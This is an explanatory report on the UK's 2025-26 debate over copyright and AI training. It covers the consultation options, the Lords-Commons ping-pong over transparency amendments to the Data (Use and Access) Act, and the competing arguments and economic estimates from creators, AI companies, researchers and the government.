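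AI developers told the government that British copyright law and continuing litigation created legal risks that discouraged them from investing and training in the UK. Getty's claim over training failed for lack of evidence that any of it happened in Britain, and a company that had trained there would have had to defend its copying. This supports the developers' argument that the law discourages local training, but it does not show that they needed an exception to sell models to British customers, since Stability defeated the copyright claims without one.

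Option 3 would have done little to help photographers against a company like Stability. The UK government said in its impact assessment that it did not know of any of the most advanced general-purpose models being trained in British data centres. It accepted that the legal effect of an opt-out was "unlikely to be significant" while developers kept training on the same works abroad.

The exception might even have weakened Getty's argument for future models, which depends on whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. Under option 3, making a model from lawfully accessible pictures would not have infringed copyright if their owners had not opted out. Getty could have opted out for its library, but a freelancer who did not know about the scheme might have lost both her claim against British developers and any claim over imported models.

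Option 1 would have dealt with the problem more directly, because it covered imported models. But the government worried about small British AI firms, many of which adapt larger companies' models. If those companies withdrew their models from the UK, the smaller firms might have nothing suitable to build on.

The cost of the case also mattered to photographers. Hersey (2025) reported in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* that Getty and Stability had each spent more than £7 million by December 2025. That is about 560 times the median visual artist's annual self-employed income. Getty dropped its main claim only at closing submissions, for lack of evidence about where the training had happened. A transparency duty covering where developers trained, as well as what they copied, might have settled that point before either side paid for a trial.

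## How did the campaign fight in Parliament in 2025?

Parliament never voted on the opt-out, which existed only as a proposal in the consultation paper. The campaign's allies in the House of Lords, led by Beeban Kidron, instead tried to amend a bill that Parliament was already considering, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (the Data Act). They wanted to add a transparency duty so that rights holders could find out which of their works AI developers had copied. Peers backed some version of this duty five times between January and June 2025, and MPs overturned it each time.

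### A data bill that left out AI training

The bill covered digital identity checks, NHS records and a map of underground pipes, among other things, but it would not have changed copyright law, which Kidron thought was a failing. On 19 November 2024, four weeks before the consultation opened, she asked ministers "why do we have a data Bill that is silent on data scraping", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024). She argued that AI systems are built from data and that developers were taking much of it from the creative industries without a licence. She also understood that the government was delaying its separate AI bill, so creators might wait a long time for another chance.

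Labour had supported similar ideas in opposition. Kidron reminded peers that the party had signed a cross-party amendment to make the voluntary robots.txt standard compulsory, on an opt-in basis. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who had to oppose Kidron's amendments in the Lords in 2025, had said in January 2024 that she hoped an earlier bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek".

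Peers had some bargaining power because the government lacked a majority in the Lords and wanted the bill passed soon. One reason for the urgency was "data adequacy", the EU's recognition that British data protection is good enough for personal data to flow freely to the UK. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, mentioned the adequacy deadline in a debate on 19 May 2025. He did not believe the bill as written actively harmed creators. But he said in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) that the consultation had "preferred the wrong option" and that the sector's trust in the government had collapsed.

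### What the January amendments would have required

Peers first defeated the government on 28 January 2025, while the consultation was still open, by 145 votes to 126. Formally they were voting on a minor change to the Information Commissioner's annual report, as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records, but the vote decided the fate of a whole package. Kidron, in *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, explained what the new clauses would do:

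- Web crawlers and general-purpose AI models linked to the UK, for instance because a company marketed them there, would have to comply with British copyright law throughout the model's life, even if the company trained it abroad.
- Companies would have to identify their crawlers and use separate ones for separate purposes, so that a website could appear in search results without supplying training data.
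- Companies would have to disclose what they had used in enough detail for creators to identify individual works.
- The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, could fine companies that broke these rules, and copyright holders could also sue them.

The package addressed several of the campaigners' complaints, including those about training abroad and about search results. Kidron based the test for a link with the UK on the Online Safety Act, which already applied to foreign companies.

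She presented the clauses as a way to keep the existing rule that developers need a licence. But as she described them, they would not have prevented ministers from introducing option 3 later. A company that relies on a copyright exception is complying with copyright law, so a duty to comply would have restricted companies less once Parliament created the exception.

A trade body for the largest technology firms objected that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Kidron replied that a model's commercial value lay in how its makers selected and weighted their material, and that each owner would learn only about their own work. This reply is convincing for a single novelist but less so for a company with a catalogue of millions of pictures, which could learn a good deal about a rival's dataset from the disclosures.

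Kidron also argued that only firms acting illegally would find disclosure burdensome, because law-abiding firms could refer to the licences they already had. But much online material does not identify its owner, so even a conscientious developer might have found it hard to list every work. The clauses covered general-purpose models, for which this difficulty was greatest.

The lobby group techUK had argued for removing the clauses by citing AI that detects cancer and forecasts floods. Kidron retorted that "AI firms do not need Dua Lipa's lyrics to cure cancer". Her point was fair for specialised medical systems, which learn from scientific data, but her clauses were aimed at models with much broader uses.

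A Commons committee removed the package in March. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins tried to restore it in May, but MPs refused, as Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright* reported. The government instead added its own clauses, promising an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months of the bill becoming law.

On 7 May Chris Bryant, the minister for the creative industries, added copyright works and the development of AI to the bill's long title, which lists its subjects. MPs approved the change without a vote (TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). Two weeks later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs that the bill "was never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)).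 That was true of the original bill, but the government had since added AI and copyright to its long title.

### How the bill went back and forth

A bill becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text. If MPs delete something peers have added, the bill returns to the Lords, who can give way, insist on their wording or offer a replacement. MPs then face the same choice. Parliamentarians call this exchange ping-pong. It normally ends with the Lords giving way, because only MPs are elected. If each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative, known as double insistence, the bill falls.

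The two Houses argued over Kidron's proposals from 12 May to 11 June. Her amendments had numbers such as 49B because she proposed them in response to Commons Amendment 49, which had deleted the January clause on disclosing individual works. The dispute had therefore narrowed from the whole January package to a transparency duty.

The Lords figures below come from the official division lists. The Commons figures come from these sources: for 14 May, Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025); for 22 May, Beyond the Vote (2025); and for June, Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) and TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025).

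| Date in 2025 | House | Decision | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Add Kidron's original package | 145–126 |
| March | Commons committee | Remove the package | – |
| 12 May | Lords | Add 49B, a transparency duty | 272–125 |
| 14 May | Commons | Reject 49B | 297–168 |
| 19 May | Lords | Add 49D, a later and looser duty | 289–118 |
| 22 May | Commons | Reject 49D | 195–124 |
| 2 June | Lords | Add 49F, requiring ministers to publish a draft transparency bill | 242–116 |
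| 3 June | Commons | Reject 49F | 317–185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | 221–116 |
| 10 June | Commons | Reject 49F again and offer concessions | 303–189 |
| 11 June | Lords | Accept the concessions | Agreed |

### The letter of May 2025

On Saturday 10 May, two days before peers voted on amendment 49B, more than 400 artists, executives and other workers in the creative industries published an open letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition organised the letter. The signatories included Elton John, Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa, Coldplay and Shirley Bassey, the writers Kazuo Ishiguro and Tom Stoppard, and the television writer Russell T Davies, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Elton John, Paul McCartney among artists urging UK government to protect copyright*. Bloomberg also named Kate Bush, the actor Ian McKellen and the conductor Simon Rattle.

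The signatories wanted the government to make AI developers disclose what they trained on, and to help create a market where developers bought licences. They backed Kidron's amendments as the way to do this. They said creators would lose "an immense growth opportunity" and their future income if they gave their work away "at the behest of a handful of powerful overseas tech companies". Without a change, they expected "years of copyright theft".

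The letter therefore supported a transparency duty, which is different from opposing the opt-out. Parliament could have adopted both, and ministers had promised transparency measures as a condition of option 3. It could also have adopted neither by leaving the law alone, but then creators would have had no better way to find out who was copying their work.

Many people confused the two. Music Business Worldwide wrote that the bill would have loosened copyright law before the government watered it down, but the bill had never contained such a provision. A month later, according to Westminster Brief, Bryant complained to MPs that the Guardian had said the bill "proposes allowing tech companies to use copyrighted material" and that a presenter on BBC radio's Today programme had repeated the claim. The confusion probably helped the campaign, because it made a vote on disclosure rules look like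 a vote on whether to let tech companies use musicians' work for free.

The letter's timing reflected a dispute over how soon transparency rules should take effect. Lord Black of Brentwood, a Conservative peer, said the government's promised reports would delay any such rules until the very end of the Parliament at the earliest. He said opt-out tools "simply do not exist", but disclosure was feasible immediately. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, asked ministers for measures that would take "months, not years".

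On 12 May peers passed 49B by 272 votes to 125. The letter may have encouraged them, but it did not win over many Labour peers. UK Parliament lists seven who supported the amendment and 120 who voted with ministers. Conservatives cast 156 votes for it, more than the whole House had cast for the January package. Three years earlier, a Conservative government had proposed an exception for AI training with no opt-out.

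### From a duty to a draft bill

Kidron reduced her demands each time MPs rejected them. The UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* sets out the three versions of her demands. All three would have applied to AI services that had many British users or were aimed at the British market, wherever the company was based, and all allowed lighter rules for small firms.

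| | 49B | 49D | 49F |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ministers had to produce | Draft regulations | Draft regulations | A draft bill |
| What AI companies would have to disclose | Individual works used, and the name, owner and purpose of each crawler | Works used and how the company obtained them | Works used, how the company obtained them, and any third party that supplied them |
| Enforcement | Compulsory, under powers that included fines | Optional | Compulsory in the draft bill |
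| Deadline | 12 months after the Act passed | Six months after the government's report | Three months after the government's report |

Amendment 49B used the data bill's terms, calling the information "business data" and AI companies "traders", so that the bill's existing enforcement powers could apply to them. MPs rejected it on 14 May, and their only stated reason was that it "would involve charges on public funds". The Commons has long claimed control over taxation and public spending, a claim known as financial privilege. When MPs rely on it, peers by convention do not insist on the same amendment, though they can propose another.

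Kidron therefore rewrote the proposal to fit the government's timetable. As she explained on 19 May in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), ministers would first publish their promised report and use it to decide how to frame the rules. The regulations would follow within six months. She also made enforcement optional, which weakened the argument about cost, since ministers would no longer have to pay a regulator to police the duty.

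Peers passed Amendment 49D by 289 votes to 118, the largest of their five majorities on the issue. UK Parliament lists 18 Labour peers voting for it, the most in any of the three votes on Kidron's versions. MPs rejected the amendment on 22 May, again citing public funds.

Financial privilege did not oblige them to do so. Before the debate, the chair told MPs that if they agreed to 49D, the official record would note that they had waived it (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). The government opposed the duty on other grounds, but because the Commons cited privilege, it did not have to state those grounds in its formal reply. Lord Brennan later complained that if this was the wrong approach, ministers should explain why.

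On 2 June, peers passed amendment 49F by 242 votes to 116. It would have required ministers to say how much copyright infringement they thought was taking place, and to publish a draft bill on transparency for parliamentary committees to examine. A draft bill has no legal force, so MPs could hardly object to its cost. On 3 June they instead replied that the statement was unnecessary, given the report and economic assessment already promised, and that it was "not appropriate" to require draft legislation within three months.

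Kidron's first clauses would have bound AI companies, but her last would only have required ministers to publish a proposal. Her later versions also allowed ministers more time. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the government's report was originally due within 12 months. Under 49B, ministers would have had to present draft regulations by June 2026. Under 49D, they could have waited until December 2026. 49F would have required a draft bill by September 2026 at the latest, but that bill might never have become law.

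### Elton John's attack on ministers

In this stage of the campaign, Dua Lipa only signed the letter, but Elton John also attacked ministers personally. On 18 May, between the Commons vote against 49B and the Lords vote for 49D, he appeared on BBC One's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, as did Tom Kiehl of UK Music.

Elton John said he felt "incredibly betrayed" and called the government "absolute losers". He said it would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale" if it let AI firms use creators' work without paying (Music Week, *Elton John calls government 'absolute losers' over AI proposals*). He also called Peter Kyle "a bit of a moron" and said the plan would "rob young people of their legacy and their income" (Zemler, *Elton John calls UK government ‘absolute losers’ over AI copyright plans*). He urged Starmer to "wise up" and said ministers had "no right to sell us down the river"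 (Newstalk ZB, *Elton John blasts UK Government over criminal copyright plans*).

Most of what Elton John said in the interview was about the opt-out, although MPs had just voted on transparency. His talk of theft and a "criminal offense" was a moral judgement, since an exception would have made much of the copying legal. The interview still put pressure on Kyle, whom few viewers would otherwise have connected with a data bill. In early June, John asked the government to "do the right thing" in a speech accepting a Creators' Champion Award, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2025).

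### Why ministers resisted

The government mainly argued that it had to finish its consultation first. About 11,500 people and organisations had responded, and Baroness Jones said ministers could not decide what the law should contain before analysing the responses. Ministers also said they did not want to legislate "piecemeal", settling transparency in one bill and leaving licensing, technical standards and enforcement for another.

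This argument had some force against all three versions. Even 49D, under which the regulations would have followed the government's report, required them to let owners identify the use of their works whatever the report concluded. Objections from respondents who thought such detailed disclosure impractical would have made no difference.

But ministers were in a weak position to complain about prejudging the consultation, since they had named a preferred option when they opened it. Jones acknowledged this on 2 June, saying Kyle regretted that the consultation and the bill had "collided", and that by indicating a preference the government "appeared to have prematurely taken a side" (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). She assured peers that the government now had "an open mind". Wiggin reported that the culture secretary had expressed similar regret.

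Ministers also said repeatedly that they believed in transparency, so they were mainly disputing its detail and timing. The Conservative peer Lord Forsyth asked why they would not at least take a power to make regulations later, which they would not have to use. Jones answered that "the powers we already have are sufficient", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Her answer was hard to reconcile with the consultation paper, in which the government had thought it might need new legislation to make companies disclose their training material.

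The government's practical argument was stronger, because every extra round of ping-pong between the two Houses delayed the bill's other measures. The government said the bill would add £10 billion to the economy and save the NHS 140,000 hours of staff time a year. The bill would also create offences covering sexual deepfakes and help coroners obtain data from social media companies. By 11 June peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, more than a fifth of that time on ping-pong.

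Some peers suspected that ministers were protecting American technology companies to please Donald Trump's administration. They quoted a February speech in which his vice-president, JD Vance, objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies". The speech is good evidence of what Washington wanted, but no peer produced evidence that Britain had promised anything in return for a trade deal.

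Many of Kidron's supporters declared interests of their own. One was a composer, another chaired the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, and several received royalties. One author told the House that AI companies had bought only one of his 20 books, for about £3,000, and that he was keen to sell them the other 19.

There was opposition in the Commons too. A peer who watched the Commons debate of 22 May counted 13 interventions during Kyle's speech, nine of them from Labour MPs, and said all 13 expressed concern. The government still won by 71 votes.

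### The last three votes

On 2 June Jones promised that the government would publish its report and impact assessment within nine months of the bill becoming law instead of 12, and report progress to Parliament after six months if it had not finished. The report would also cover models trained overseas and how to enforce any rules. Peers still passed 49F. When ministers turned these concessions into formal amendments, peers rejected them and on 4 June insisted on 49F by 221 votes to 116.

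This raised the prospect of double insistence. Jones accused peers of contemplating something "unprecedented", the collapse of a bill that did nothing to weaken copyright. Kidron replied that the Lords were insisting on an amendment to the bill for the first time, so only the Commons could now cause it to fall. MPs could accept 49F, offer something else, or insist and lose the bill. Another peer, citing Lords Library research, said 14 bills that began in the Lords had gone through at least three rounds of ping-pong since 1997.

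Kidron then gave up most of her remaining leverage when she told the House, according to Westminster Brief, "I will accept the choice the Government make". Ministers now knew they could reject 49F without risking the bill, provided they offered some alternative. She could hardly have kept threatening the bill for long, because her own supporters did not want to destroy it and the number of Conservatives voting for her proposals had fallen from 156 on 12 May to 83, according to UK Parliament. Lord Knight, who had voted for 49D, sided with the government on 4 June. He said peers were "perilously close" to losing an important bill, that it was time to listen to the elected House, and that ministers had made some modest movement.

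On 10 June MPs rejected 49F again and sent back the concessions that peers had already refused. Kidron called this "as cynical as it is bewildering".

Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, made a final attempt on 11 June, proposing to put a disclosure duty directly into copyright law. Companies would have had to publish a statement of the works they had trained on and how they had obtained them, except where they had a licence. The exception would have given companies a reason to buy licences, because they could then keep the details of their training data private. Rights holders would have enforced the duty in court at their own expense, so it would not have required public money.

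In some ways his amendment was stronger than Kidron's last version, since it would have applied to AI companies without waiting for another bill. But by then the official opposition had decided not to prolong the dispute. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, blamed the government for the deadlock but said the two Houses should avoid protracted disagreement. Hogan Lovells' *UK Data (Use and Access) Bill copyright clauses finally agreed* (2025) reports that peers accepted the Commons terms that day. Harbottle & Lewis' *The UK’s Data (Use and Access) Bill passes as Lords’ concede* describes the outcome as a concession by the Lords on AI transparency.

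### What the Data Act required

Three sections of the Data Act deal with copyright and AI. Section 135 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment within nine months, and section 136 required a report by the same deadline. Section 137 required a progress statement within six months unless the government had already published both documents.

Section 136, *Report on the use of copyright works in the development of AI*, specified what the report had to contain. Ministers had to consider all four options from the consultation, along with any alternatives they thought appropriate. They also had to make proposals on:

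- technical tools for controlling crawlers and the use of works in training;
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data;
- what developers should disclose about the works they use and how they obtain them;
- licensing, including licences granted by and to individuals and small businesses;
- enforcement, including by a regulator.

Each proposal had to cover AI systems developed outside the UK, and ministers had to consider the likely effects on copyright owners and AI developers.

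These sections placed no obligations on AI companies. Ministers had to make proposals about disclosure, but they could propose voluntary guidance, and the Act did not require them to carry out their proposals. The Act also did not rule out the opt-out, which was one of the four options ministers had to consider.

### A defeat or a lever?

The result was a defeat for the signatories of the May 2025 letter, who had asked for a transparency duty and got only a promise that ministers would write about one. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat peer and former children's television presenter, had warned colleagues about such promises. She said that in her 15 years in the House, ministers had often assured her that they would make changes later, "only to realise that 'later' never comes".

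The Act was more useful against the opt-out. The consultation had set no date for a decision, and ministers had published it without a full assessment of what each option would cost. The Act required them to produce that assessment, compare option 3 with the alternatives and explain themselves to Parliament within nine months. That period, counted from the day the Act became law, ended on 18 March 2026. Ministers published their report that day, abandoning their preference for option 3.

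Peers can take much of the credit for the shorter deadline and the wider report. Jones said on 2 June that Kidron's original amendment had "specifically highlighted" the two added subjects, overseas training and enforcement. She also called the new timetable a response to the shared view that these issues needed resolving quickly. On 22 May, the Conservative MP Sir Julian Lewis suggested that Kyle would not have offered such detailed alternatives without the Lords' persistence, and Kyle acknowledged their work in reply (Lewis, 2025, in *DSIT*).

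The votes' effect on ministers' views of the opt-out itself is less clear. The government added the original report and assessment to the bill before the letter appeared and ping-pong began, so the May and June votes cannot explain those additions. The January defeat, the consultation responses and the newspaper campaign may all have contributed. A Labour peer who voted with the government on 2 June thought Kidron had already "won that battle", because no government could now act on AI and copyright without taking account of her concerns. He meant this as a reason for her to stop, but she carried on because creators still had no legal right to find out whether a developer had used their work.

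## What did AI companies, researchers and libraries answer?

Technology companies argued that keeping British copyright law strict would not get creators paid, because developers could train their models elsewhere. Large developers already did so in the United States, where they relied on fair use. The companies said that under a strict law they would go on training there and Britain would lose the investment. Universities and libraries complained separately that copyright was hindering research that had little to do with chatbots or music.

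### Training abroad

techUK (2025) argued that failure to agree on a compromise would not slow AI down, but Britain would lose its chance to shape it. Matthew Sinclair made a similar case for the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many of the largest AI developers. He told the Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025 that whether companies trained their models in Britain or America made no difference to the creative industries but did matter to the British AI industry.

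Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the same hearing that licensing deals were mostly between large publishers and large AI companies, and that British start-ups could not afford to compete for them. She was also worried about university researchers, who can mine copyright works for non-commercial research but lose that right when they start a company to sell the results.

The companies were largely right about the existing law. Getty's abandoned claim against Stability AI had shown how training abroad could put a developer beyond the reach of British copyright. But their argument was weaker against option 1, which would also have covered models trained abroad. Sinclair addressed this in CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum’s attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), where he doubted that developers would find it practical to license works for special British versions of their models, at least not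 on a scale that would make up for the deals rights holders might lose in a more open global market.

### Is training a kind of reading?

Sinclair also argued that copyright was never meant to control learning. He told peers that people read, watch and listen, then sell work that draws on what they have learned, without owing the authors anything. He thought AI models did the same with publicly available material. In his view, owners should be able to sue if a model's output copied their work, and developers might need to pay for distinctive datasets that were not public, but training itself should not require payment.

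Viscount Colville of Culross, who works in television, asked whether developers had to make copies to build their datasets. Sinclair agreed that they did, but called this copying "non-expressive" because developers generally don't share the copies with the world. He said this was why other countries had created exceptions. His comparison with reading is therefore an argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that British law already allows commercial training.

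Lord Knight objected that when he reads a book or a newspaper, somebody has paid for it. Sinclair replied that a developer with lawful access has also either paid or used free material, and he accepted that an exception need not cover material obtained unlawfully. His reply does not settle whether the price of one subscription should cover training a product that millions of people may use instead of the newspaper.

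The companies had a better case on the practical difficulty of licensing everything. Sinclair said that some models learn from billions of web pages, each worth almost nothing. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, gave the example of blurry photographs, which can help train the vision systems of self-driving cars but are useless to almost anybody else. The licensing deals that campaigners cited do not show how a developer could find and pay the owners of a million such photographs.

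Some supporters of an exception doubted that it would cost creators anything. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that wanted option 2, noted that the government had admitted its 2021 consultation produced almost no quantitative evidence that creators lost money when AI models were trained on their work. But that consultation predated ChatGPT and the popular image generators, so it could hardly have recorded the losses that illustrators and translators later reported.

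### Why OpenAI rejected option 3

OpenAI wanted option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. Its *Response to UK copyright consultation* presented this as the best way for Britain to compete with other countries and become "the AI capital of Europe". Japan and Singapore allow commercial data mining without giving owners an opt-out, although Japan excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Fair use in the United States has no opt-out either. Option 3 would have made Britain stricter than these countries.

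OpenAI called option 3 "unworkable", according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK AI and copyright consultation*. The company warned that if opting out was easy, most copyright material might become unavailable, which would mainly benefit large companies that already held a lot of data. It also pointed out that the European opt-out lacked clear technical standards. Creators had called the opt-out unworkable too, but because they feared it would be too hard to use.

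OpenAI had a commercial interest in this argument, because rivals such as Google and Meta own platforms full of users' uploads. The argument is still reasonable, and it applies more strongly to small British firms. The UK government recognised in its impact assessment that access to users' content gives large companies an advantage.

Other parts of the industry were willing to accept an opt-out. Press Gazette reported that Google asked for an amended version of option 3. In a letter to the technology secretary opposing the Lords amendments to the data bill, techUK called the opt-out "the fairest balance". In *Permission to learn*, the think tank Onward argued that only option 2 or a carefully designed version of option 3 would do much for British competitiveness.

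Walker was still defending option 3 in December 2025, when the committee's chair reminded him that the government had moved on. Like the ministers who had proposed it, he saw the plan as a way to bring AI training to Britain and create a licensing market there. He thought people had dismissed it too quickly and that the two sides had spent the year in a "standoff".

But a company that disliked the price of a licence could still have trained on the same web pages in America. Walker also promised that bringing training to Britain would get creators more licences, which is hard to reconcile with Sinclair's view that where training happens makes no difference to them.

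Both men opposed a duty to disclose individual works. Sinclair said it would require "the largest regulatory disclosure in history", and that too much detail would help people sabotage a model by planting bad data. Walker warned that companies would train elsewhere if British law made them reveal trade secrets. He also cited a Press Gazette list of 36 significant licensing deals from the previous year, most of them in the United States, where no such duty existed. Those deals show that large companies can agree on a price without disclosure, but they are less encouraging for an illustrator who does not know whether anybody has copied her work. Walker acknowledged that smaller rights holders might be in a different position.

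### The case for wider research rights

Section 29A already lets university researchers mine journals for non-commercial purposes, but the line between commercial and non-commercial research is often unclear. A scientist may mine articles for a university project and later want to develop a drug with a company. Her university may then need another licence for articles it has already paid to read. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for libraries and researchers, objects to making them pay publishers again.

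EARE (2025), an alliance of research and innovation organisations, preferred option 2. Its members argued that a comparatively small economy with no early lead in AI could make progress only through open and cooperative research, and that copyright was the wrong tool for problems raised by AI. They also said section 29A and the exception for temporary copies already let developers train on copyright works. Many rights holders would dispute that, and EARE itself called the law uncertain.

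*Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, an article in Times Higher Education, drew on an Indian government working paper to argue that nobody could clear the rights in all the material that machine learning uses. It said voluntary licensing would favour established companies with the most money, and that models might become more biased if their developers could afford only a narrow range of sources. BILETA, an association of law and technology academics, also chose option 2. It warned of "opt-out shopping" where copies of the same work carried different opt-out statements.

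Some researchers wanted a narrower exception. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025) agreed with creators that an opt-out would be technically difficult, and added that it would raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. The Glasgow researchers wanted to keep the rule that developers must get permission first, but extend the section 29A exception to all research, including commercial research, until a product reached the market. The developer would then have to disclose what it had used and obtain licences.

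This would help the scientist with the drug project, and a start-up could test its idea before paying for data. It would also delay the hardest negotiation until the model was finished. A novelist who refused a licence at that stage would be asking the company to withdraw or retrain a model it had already spent money on. If the law backed her, she would have a strong bargaining position, but the company might prefer to launch the product in another country.

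Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2025) sided more firmly with creators, calling for stronger transparency rules and procedures for compensation. The University of Southampton's *Response to the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Consultation* asked for an approach that would protect creators without hindering research.

The consultation probably under-represented people who mine data without building AI models for sale. The UK government noted that researchers and heritage organisations had responded, but that the AI users who responded might not reflect the full range of industries using AI.

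### The £220 billion and £182 billion forecasts

Lobbyists for an exception also cited large economic estimates. Microsoft asked the consultancy Public First to estimate how different rules on data mining would affect the economy. It worked out which tasks AI could help with in different occupations, then estimated how far restrictions on data and delays to new products would reduce the benefit. AI could add £510 billion to the economy by 2035, according to its report *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses*, but up to £220 billion of that could be lost under the wrong rules. The commentator James O'Malley, in *Britain seems to have taken the worst possible position*, put the £510 billion at around 15% of GDP.

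The £220 billion is the gap between the most permissive of four scenarios, an exception with no opt-out, and the most restrictive, in which companies would need licences for all copyright content. It is not an estimate of what Britain would gain from option 3. Public First expected an opt-out with transparency rules to leave the economy £160 billion better off than under the most restrictive scenario and £60 billion worse off than under the most permissive one.

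The £220 billion may not be the cost of leaving the law alone, either. In the most restrictive scenario, new AI models would reach Britain later than they reached the EU, and firms might avoid routine tasks such as uploading documents for a chatbot to analyse. Under the existing law, British customers could already use models trained abroad, so the scenario is closer to a harsh version of option 1 than to option 0.

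Public First left out any extra licensing income for rights holders, which it thought was unlikely to make up for the losses. Its forecast was also much more optimistic about AI than the official one. The government cited an estimate, based on work by the OECD, that AI adoption might be worth between £55 billion and £140 billion in 2030. Public First's estimate is bound to be higher because it is for 2035, but the amount it thought copyright rules alone could cost was above the top of the government's range.

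The consultancy also claimed that more than a million British businesses used specialised mining tools, based on its finding that 19% of the businesses in its main survey did. A million is probably far too many, because the survey covered only businesses with employees, with roughly equal numbers of micro, small, medium and large ones, and most British businesses have no employees. The survey is better evidence that mining matters in particular industries, such as life sciences and finance, where about a third of firms used these tools for work such as clinical trials and fraud detection.

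UK Day One, a think tank that became the Centre for British Progress, estimated £182 billion. According to CCIA, its study compared the paths of AI investment in the UK and the EU with the path in the United States, and assumed that other obstacles to investment would disappear. Sinclair defended that assumption because the government was trying to remove those obstacles. Even so, the estimate describes what might happen if many other policies succeeded. The comparison is also a poor argument for option 3, since it counted the EU as restrictive even though the EU already had an opt-out.

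A third study, CCIA's *Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), covered investment over a single year and produced a much smaller number. Europe Economics, the consultancy that did the work, found that AI-related investment would be 17% to 38% lower without an exception. Sinclair told peers that this amounted to about £1 billion to £2 billion a year. The estimate drew on a survey in which 66% of respondents said projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected data mining and Britain did not. The respondents worked in or invested in AI, so they knew the business well but also stood to gain from the exception.

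### How publishers replied

Three publishers' organisations paid another consultancy, Oliver & Ohlbaum, to review these studies. In the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails* (2026), the association's chief executive, Owen Meredith, accused the technology companies of ignoring the real constraints on AI in Britain and the damage to the creative industries. The reviewers thought skills, computing capacity, energy and land were more important constraints than copyright. None of the three studies had measured losses in the creative sector, so none could show whether the country as a whole would gain or money would simply move from British rights holders to American technology firms.

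Sinclair answered that the studies had never claimed to assess every effect of an exception. He said it was unfair to judge them by the standards of a full government appraisal, and that officials could combine them with evidence about creators. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it is less helpful to anyone who quoted the £220 billion as a reason to change the law, because a minister choosing between the options would also need to know the losses.

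The two sides also disagreed about licensing. Publishers said a market was already growing and that collective licences could make it larger. Sinclair pointed out that every deal the reviewers cited involved at least one American organisation, and that fair use protected American developers. He asked why a British exception would destroy licensing if it could thrive in America.

One likely reason American developers buy licences is that they do not yet know how far fair use protects them. Walker told peers that about 20 significant lawsuits were testing fair use in the United States. A company that might lose such a case has a reason to buy a licence now, and a clear British exception would have removed that reason for works whose owners had not opted out. Deals for private archives would probably have continued.

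Sinclair also cited Japan, where he knew of no evidence that a broad copyright exception had harmed the creative industries. The publishers' reviewers reported complaints from Japanese rights holders. These complaints do not prove economic harm, but individual illustrators could have lost work or income even while Japanese animation and games continued to succeed.

### The government's assessment

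The UK government's March 2026 impact assessment described the likely effects of the options but put no money value on the costs or benefits of any of them, because the evidence and the law abroad were changing too quickly.

| Option | Creative industries | British AI developers | People and businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Licensing should grow, at a pace that depends on foreign law and on tools for blocking crawlers | A significant constraint on training large general-purpose models, and possibly on smaller ones | Copyright may slow adoption, probably in a small share of businesses |
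| 1: licences always required | Probably more income, unless developers withdraw their models | Higher costs, especially for small firms | More trust in the models, but perhaps fewer models and higher prices |
| 2: broad exception | Less licensing income and weaker reasons to invest; size uncertain | The most helpful option, though other barriers remain | Use may grow, but the effect is highly uncertain |
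| 3: exception with opt-out | Uncertain; income could rise or fall | Better than now, but less attractive than option 2 | Use may grow; foreign models stay available |

The evidence supported the technology sector's claim that copyright discouraged AI training in Britain. Ministers accepted that existing law effectively prevented companies from training foundation models there, and knew of no frontier model trained in a British data centre. British companies' share of the world's notable AI models had fallen from around 11% in 2010–14 to none in 2025. But the government thought energy costs and a shortage of computing capacity might also explain that decline. The AI sector's output had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 under the same copyright law.

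Other evidence in the assessment suggests that copyright was seldom the main obstacle. About one in three AI start-ups were considering leaving Britain, but they mentioned funding and access to a larger market more often than regulation of any kind. In an official survey, only about 1% of businesses said that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. This casts some doubt on Public First's forecast, in which most of the gains come from businesses adopting AI, although a stricter law could make copyright a bigger obstacle.

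The government also supported the publishers' claim about who would benefit from a broad exception, as it expected foreign firms to capture most of the licensing income that British rights holders would lose under option 2. It cited American research which found that technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25% more on research and development, but this correlation cannot show that copyright law caused the difference.

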